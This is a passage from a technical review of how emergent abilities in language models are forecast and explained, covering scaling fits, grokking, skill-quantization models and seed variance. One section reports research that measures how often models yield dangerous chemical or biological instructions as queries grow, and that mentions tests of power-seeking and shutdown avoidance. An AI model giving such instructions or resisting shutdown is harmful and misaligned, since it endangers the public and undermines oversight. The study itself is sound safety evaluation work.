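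Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small the models behind such a forecast can be. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each training step. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no regular curve appeared. With 64, the curve was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An irregular curve through a few small models may therefore reflect poor tuning.

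Long extrapolations remain risky even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, and the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values of $\ell_\infty$. They also compared two transformer designs, which differ in whether a rescaling step called normalisation comes before or after each layer's main computation. The fitted curves eventually favour normalising afterwards if each design has its own $\ell_\infty$, but normalising beforehand stays ahead if both share one. The same training runs therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on an assumption that can't be settled with small models.

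Even an accurate forecast of loss does not show what a model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, hold that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same text. A developer can therefore choose the better of two designs without knowing which abilities either will have at a given loss. Forecasts of task scores have been much less reliable. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with model size. They also concede that small experiments are of limited use for predicting large-scale results when the training text changes. This is a serious restriction because developers change the training text all the time.

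### Sampling until the model succeeds

Schaeffer and colleagues detected very low success rates by adding test questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead sampled random answers to each question until $r$ of them passed a check. They estimated the success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts. Estimates for single questions are rough, because one lucky early success can make a rare ability look common, but the method detects improvements at success rates so low that an ordinary test would record only zeros.

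To forecast from these rates, they multiplied token probabilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues had. They assumed that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of model size, with the same exponent throughout, and that it would reach zero in a good enough model. The success rate is then

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

Plotted this way, success rates should lie on a straight line. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 1,000. The tenfold increase in size has multiplied $-\ln P$ by 0.6, from 11.5 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the success rate will be 1.6% at 10 billion parameters, 8% at 100 billion and 22% at a trillion. A conventional test would probably show no successes for the first two models.

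The group trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. The tasks were HumanEval (writing short programs), a test of reasoning about dates, and a test of naming films from rows of emojis. They made one forecast from the average over all questions and another by fitting each question separately. In the second, they also used the loss on the right answer where successes were too rare.

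| Task and series | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question | Error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Dates, mixed | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 2% |
| Emoji films, mixed | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% | 19% |

The abstract gives the 0.05% error, the best of the four. On the emoji film task, the more elaborate forecast did worse than the simple one. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. Even so, the results are good evidence against the strong claim of unpredictability, because the emoji task was a standard example of an emergent ability and its very low success rates rose along a predictable line.

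On eight tasks that required the models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, Hu and colleagues found that five improved faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three lacked data because the smallest models never succeeded. The group proved that having several steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits progress and the whole task slows down relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits that can solve the task. One works tolerably in small models and improves slowly, while another starts out worse but improves quickly, so the curve steepens when the second overtakes the first. A curve with two circuits did fit the data better, but it would be expected to, since it has four adjustable numbers instead of two. The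 group admits that it tested the idea only superficially. If the idea is right, a forecast from small models is too low because it is based on the slowly improving circuit, and the remedy would be to look inside the model for the other one.

### The wrong options in a multiple-choice test

Repeated sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement. These tests are also hard to forecast by other means, even though the model assigns a probability to every option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain the difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a follow-up to the *Mirage* paper.

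To grade a multiple-choice test, a computer takes the probability the model gives to the correct option among all possible continuations and divides it by the total probability of the listed options. The model gets the question right only if the correct option has the largest share. A share of 0.4 is therefore enough if the other three options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6.

Consider three invented models of increasing size that answer the same question:

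| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Correct option's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 36% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles with each larger model, so the first two values are enough to guess the third. But the grade goes from right to wrong and back, because the medium model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. The correct option's share of the probability also dips, so a continuous score doesn't solve the problem if it depends on the wrong options.

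Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve tests. For each question, they computed how strongly each quantity correlated with training computation across models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. That fell to 40% when they converted the probability to a share of the total for the listed options, and fell further when they graded answers as right or wrong. The Brier score was hardly better than the share. The quantities ranked in much the same order on the other tests.

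Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the fluctuations, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only where one of them competes with the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The group saw some hope because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They made no forecasts. Their correlations explain why extending an accuracy curve is unreliable, but don't show how much a model of the wrong options would help.

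### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also stay flat while its components move in opposite directions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks where performance jumps abruptly, and sorted the questions by difficulty. To score a model on a question, they subtracted the correct option's share of the probability from 1, squared the result and made it negative, so that higher scores are better. They classed a question as hard if models below the jump did badly on it on average.

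As training computation increased, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started its second rise. One of the hard questions, from MMLU, asks where heat "doesn't" flow. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an answer that would be right without the negation, and only 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

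Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard, using only models below the threshold.
2. Fit a curve of score against computation to the easy group and another to the hard group, and extend both past the threshold.
3. Average the two curves, since the overall score lies between them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relation between score and accuracy in the small models.

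The method was tested on MMLU, arithmetic and a test in Persian. On MMLU, it forecast the rise in performance, which a standard S-shaped curve fitted to results from the same models failed to predict.

This is less impressive as a forecast than it looks, because Wu and Lo located each threshold by hand on a graph that already included the larger models. A real forecaster would not know where the threshold was. They also chose the form of the curves (a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions) to suit the shapes they had observed, and high-degree polynomials can swing sharply just beyond the data. Sorting questions by the small models' scores may also create part of the pattern. If those models tend to pick option A, questions whose answer is A will look easy, and a larger model without that tendency will seem to get worse at them. The cancellation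 plausibly explains some flat curves, but Wu and Lo doubt that it explains all of them.

### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still performs at chance on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller size, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples moves this threshold to still smaller models. Researchers can measure how the threshold shifts as they use fewer examples, then estimate where it would be with almost none.

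Like Du and colleagues, they treat the score as flat until the pretraining loss $\ell$ falls below a threshold, but they make the rise after it a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the score at chance, $A$ the steepness of the rise, and $E$ the threshold. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$ through what they call an emergence law:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

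They fit all the constants at once to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints, giving more weight to runs with few examples. Then they set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

They checked their forecasts on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model scored at or very near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (a test of common sense) and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical). The two larger models passed the threshold on all four during training. Using only the smallest model, they predicted each threshold to within 0.1 units of loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much training computation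 as the best model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

This is the most direct answer to the claim that scores at chance contain no information about what comes next. The range is short, though. Snell and colleagues compare their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, when forecasting abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. All four tests were also already known to have a threshold. The formula assumes a threshold, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

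They also made a forecast that nobody could check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test, even at 70 billion parameters. The emergence law predicted that the threshold would come at a loss 0.15 units lower, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 units, which the group counts as a success in its other forecasts, would here more than double the required model size.

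It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further training would have produced, or only bring out an ability the model already had. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which forecasts performance on a hard task from scores on simpler, correlated tasks, without fine-tuning.

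### The same model with more queries

A behaviour can also appear for the first time because more people use a model, even if the model hasn't changed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to forecast such cases as the number of queries to the same model grows.

Each query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the model almost always refuses. The group estimates this probability for every query in a small test and looks at the highest values. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they find that for large $n$, roughly,

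$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

This has the same form as Hu's formula, with queries in place of parameters. The researchers fit the constants to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. If the worst query in 100 had a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 had a probability of one in 10,000, the formula would give 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

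They applied this method to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models underlying them. To reduce the computation, they tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum, compared with 72% over all settings. Some misses were very large, and the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for the transformed probabilities, did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

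In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key ingredient. Their forecasts of when some query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the model's standing instructions instead of the question.

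The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%. An observer might well call the behaviour emergent, although the model had the same small tendency towards it all along. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble those in the test, but people trying to get round a model's safeguards have good reason to change their queries.

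### A smooth index and steep single tests

Published benchmark results show both steady and sudden progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch estimates that the top score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the period.

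Scores on single tests can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 (unrelated to ARC Challenge) is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available at the test's release in March 2026. It later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. At Epoch's rate, the index would have risen by about seven points in those six months.

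The two patterns are compatible because, as with the pooled leaderboard scores, steep rises at different times average out to a gradual one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a similar result by Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends in the average of dozens of tests than in individual ones. But a forecaster can't use the index to predict which test's score will rise next.

The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is nearly a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of the odds of success. Those odds were about 1:200 in March, 1:2.3 in July and 1.7:1 in September. Extending the line from March to July would have given a forecast in the 60s for September. But three points are too few to establish a trend, and in March there was only one, so nobody could have drawn a line then.

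These scores don't isolate the effect of model size. The three scores come from models by two companies, and the models may differ in training text, architecture, training after the initial phase and computation used per answer. Scores also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to the puzzles. The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, and ARC Prize treats that score as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. That 37-point gap is larger than the gain from July to September, even though the network was the same.

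## Small networks trained on tasks with known solutions

To find out what changes inside a network when its performance jumps, researchers train small networks on tasks they already know a correct procedure for. They can then look for that procedure in the weights and measure how it grows during training. Small networks also take little compute to train, so a researcher can train hundreds of them, save as many checkpoints as needed and test every possible input.

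### Grokking

One popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on this and similar operations, mostly with a modulus of 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the possible modular division problems and got nearly all of those right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

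The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most other changes to the training. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in the best-known run to show how late generalisation can occur. On one polynomial operation, their networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

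### The algorithm and how it grew

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, on 30% of the problems with a modulus of 113. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It had learned to treat numbers as angles:

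1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a vector, maps $a$ and $b$ to the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network uses only a few frequencies $k$.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values in pairs and add or subtract the products. By the school formulas for the sum of two angles, this gives the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$.
3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$ and add up the frequencies:

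$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80, the correct answer 17 makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113, a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1. For the wrong answer 25, the cosine is 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. With equal weights $\alpha_k$, the totals are 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the wrong one.

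This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. Few claims about the inside of a network are this well supported, because the formula gives the output for every possible input and the ablation results match what it implies.

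Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, which they computed throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it measures how well the trigonometric circuit performs alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems with those frequencies removed from the outputs, so it measures how well the network can do from memory.

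| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test curves hardly move while the network gradually shifts from memorisation to the trigonometric circuit. Test performance jumps later, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

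A simplified model by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, helps to explain how a gradual change inside can have a sudden effect outside. The output is the sum of a generalising circuit with strength $w_G$ and a memorising circuit with strength $w_M$. On a test problem, the memorising circuit confidently favours a wrong answer. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the right one is

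$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_G-w_M)}}$$

Suppose $w_G$ rises steadily from 1 to 9 while $w_M$ falls steadily from 9 to 1. The probability rises from 0.03% to 99.97%, going from 12% to 88% in the middle quarter of the change. If the two strengths cross at about the same time on most problems, accuracy jumps.

Grokking can't be only a product of all-or-nothing scoring, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual. That is true of circuit formation, but less so of the clean-up, when the total size of the weights fell sharply and the weights quickly became concentrated in a few frequencies. Both measures also depend on the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have computed them before training finished. The group also says it can't predict when the jump will come.

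The measures don't transfer smoothly even to closely related tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that for modular subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies greatly increases the loss, because the network also depends on others. Networks can also solve the same task with different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same additions, so knowing one correct procedure doesn't show which one a network will learn.

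### Competing circuits

Varma and colleagues also asked why a network that already answers every training problem correctly should change at all. Weight decay adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger output scores still lower the prediction loss, because they make correct answers more confident, but larger weights raise the penalty. Training therefore favours circuits that produce a given score with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but is learned more slowly.

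A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it gets less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already handles new examples, and its efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical size of training set at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on modular addition with a modulus of 113:

- *Efficiency.* They trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing to learn but the examples themselves. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same output score. Networks that had generalised did not.
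- *Ungrokking.* They took a network with perfect test accuracy and continued to train it on only part of the same data. Below a certain amount of data, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the transition was sharp.
- *Weight decay.* The final accuracy after ungrokking was the same for all strengths of weight decay, because the strength of the penalty doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.
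- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training problems, at least six clearly settled at a middling test accuracy. In one example, it was 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. The network was trained further on only some of its original examples, all of which it could already solve, yet it lost the general method. This is hard to explain if grokking is simply the discovery of a better solution. The semi-grokking result is weaker evidence, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely.

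The account's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, which Power's best-known run didn't use. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may itself favour efficient circuits, but they didn't test this. Nanda's networks, however, grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

Delayed generalisation also occurs where this circuit explanation doesn't obviously apply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues attribute the induced cases to very large initial weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no layers or neurons. A delayed rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that one circuit has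 replaced another, and Nanda needed evidence from inside the network to show that.

### Steps from depth alone

A plateau followed by a rapid rise can also occur without any memorised solution to clear away. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed this for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, with a strength $s$. In a network with two layers of weights, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two layers for one mode. The network has learned the mode when $ab = s$. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

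$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that starts at $u_0$ and levels off at $s$. Growth is slow at first because each layer changes in proportion to the other, and both are small. (A single layer would follow $\tau\,dw/dt = s - w$ and learn fastest at the beginning.)

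The network learns stronger modes first because $s$ multiplies time in the exponent. With $\tau = 1$ and $u_0$ at one millionth, a mode of strength 1 reaches 10% of its final value at time 5.8 and 90% at time 8.0. A mode of strength 0.5 reaches 10% at time 10.9 and 90% at time 15.3. Smaller initial weights delay the rise, but going from 10% to 90% always takes $(\tau/2s)\ln 81$. The curve therefore looks more abrupt when the initial weights are smaller, although it is smooth throughout.

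The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and initial weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that it approximated simulations that started from small random weights well. It also roughly fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. A more basic restriction, which *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also notes, is that a deep linear network can represent only linear relations between input and output, however many layers it has, so it could never learn modular addition from separate symbols. The theory shows that depth is enough to produce steps, but not that depth causes any particular step in a transformer.

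### Many small steps under a smooth curve

If a network learns many skills at different times, the total loss can be smooth even though each skill arrives suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out when this gives the power laws that researchers observe. They make three assumptions. Knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. And the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th skill is needed on a share of examples

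$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each example needs one skill, and that its loss is $\ell_1$ without the skill and $\ell_0$ with it. After $n$ skills, the average loss is

$$L_n = \ell_0 + (\ell_1-\ell_0)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; \ell_0 + \frac{\ell_1-\ell_0}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

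because the sum is close to the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity. Take $\alpha = 1$, so that frequencies are proportional to $1/k^2$:

| Skills learned | Share of examples still unsolved | Reduction from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006 points |

Each skill appears all at once, but after the first few, each new one lowers the average loss too little to see on a graph. Someone who tested only the 101st skill would see performance jump from nothing to perfect.

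Two more assumptions relate the removable loss to model size and data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns a number of skills proportional to $N$, and the removable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If each skill requires a fixed number of examples, the rarest skill a model can learn from $D$ examples has a rank proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. For $\alpha = 1$, a model would learn ten times as many skills with ten times the parameters, but only about three times as many with ten times the data.

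Michaud and colleagues tested the model on a task designed to fit it, multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of bits. One part identifies which of 500 subtasks to do, and the rest holds 100 random bits. Each subtask uses its own three of these bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Networks with 10 to 500 neurons learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law in network size, data and training time.

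The detailed predictions hold less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) measured how fast the loss fell with training steps on the same task and found that the exponent depended on the settings of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With the best settings, the exponent tended to lie between the predictions of the quantisation model and a "Domino" model, in which completing one skill sets off the next. For frequencies proportional to $1/k^2$, those predictions are 0.5 and 1, respectively.

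The evidence from language models is weaker still. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several. They suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills, but any gradual curve can be broken into enough small steps, so gradual curves can't refute the hypothesis. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise. They concede that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation and say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

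They also tried to count the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights each token would change in training, and many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the models' loss curve implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite different ones.

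### Skills that build on each other

The quantisation model doesn't explain how a network acquires a skill. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) partly explains this by giving each parity subtask its own mathematical function and deriving the learning curve. As *Position* (2025) explains, learning a skill in this model amounts to learning one of Saxe's modes, so each skill follows an S-shaped curve. The derivation yields the same exponents for parameters and data as Michaud's. However, the skill functions are built into the model, so it shows when a skill grows but not how a network finds which three bits matter.

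Both models also treat skills as independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) names this as a main limitation of multitask parity and adds composite subtasks, which require the parity of the bits from two or more simpler ones. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, go further and derive an order of learning. In their theory, the time to acquire a skill $q$ is

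$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa_q$ is its difficulty given the skills the network already has. A rare skill can therefore come early if most of its parts are in place.

With 64 independent parity tasks, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task, and the network generally learned more frequent tasks first (rank correlation −0.80). Minniti and colleagues then built tasks whose answer is 1 unless two parities are both 1. Each task had one private parity and one that it shared with other tasks. A network that has learned only the private parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so the loss should plateau at half a bit. In the example they show, the loss did plateau near that level, then fell again once the network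 learned the shared parity. This is better evidence for discrete skills than a single drop, because the theory predicts the height of the plateau.

The order depended, however, on how often each task appeared. When composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as the simpler tasks they build on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When composite tasks were five times as frequent, networks mostly learned them first, apparently by a direct route. A person's list of prerequisites may therefore not match the order in which a network learns.

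Minniti and colleagues also studied a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints and built a simplified model with 35.7% of the parameters, which chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. The result comes close to coarse-grained emergence, because a simpler description predicts most of what the network does. They have not yet shown that changing a skill in the simplified model has the same effect as changing the corresponding mechanism in the transformer.

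*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) takes a different approach and predicts where a threshold will lie. It concerns transformers that learn an artificial language, including which properties can go with which entities. Picture the entities and properties as two sets of dots, with a line for every pairing seen in training. With few lines, the dots form small separate clusters. If $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties are joined at random with probability $p$, an entity has about $p|K|$ properties, each of which leads to about $p|E|$ further entities. Clusters grow without limit once $p^2|E||K|$ exceeds 1, which happens when the number of lines exceeds

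$$p\,|E|\,|K| = \sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

At about that point, most dots start to join one large cluster, and a network could infer pairings it has never seen. If there are four times as many of each, entities and properties, the threshold should be four times as high, although there are 16 times as many possible pairings. Forecasters of emergent abilities lack this kind of prediction, but making it requires a complete list of entities and properties, which exists here only because the researchers invented the language.

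### What carries over to language models

The long delay in grokking probably doesn't carry over to large language models in its original form. Nanda's network trained on the same 3,800 or so problems for thousands of epochs before it generalised, while a large language model sees most of its training text once or a few times and can't memorise all of it first. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a while. Michaud's networks learned their subtasks abruptly even when every training batch was new, so abrupt learning can occur without repeated data, though the delay after memorisation may require it.

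Modular addition is also a closed task, with one rule and a right answer for each of 12,769 inputs. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking is sharp because there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. Ordinary text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. If partial solutions exist, performance should improve gradually. Three-digit addition may be an example, because a model can learn to add without carrying before it learns to carry.

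A flat score can hide progress in networks of any size, and Hu's repeated sampling and Snell's fine-tuning have already detected such progress in language models. Researchers have also directly observed abrupt internal changes in language models, such as the formation of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text. But the specific progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used don't transfer to language models, because defining them required reverse-engineering the fully trained network by hand.

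Toy tasks also show how much data a good forecast may need. On a parity task with 4 relevant bits out of 40, networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still reports an accurate extrapolation of the learning curve, but each point it uses is an average over more than 100 training runs with different seeds.

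## The same model trained from different random seeds

An average over 100 training runs can rise smoothly even if no single run does. To see what individual runs do, researchers train a network of each size many times, changing only the random seed. This gives a distribution of scores for each size. If the scores are close together, one run per size is enough to draw a curve. If they fall into two separate groups, the shape of a curve drawn from one run per size depends on which group each run falls into.

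### Two clusters of runs at one size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied this design to small transformers that learn addition. The networks wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, so that a carry came before the digit that needed it. Markers in the problem showed which digits belonged together. The training problems had numbers of up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a network could pass only by extending its method to longer numbers, called length generalisation. They varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers. They trained 200 networks at each size and tested each on 64,000 problems, enough to rule out luck in the choice of problems.

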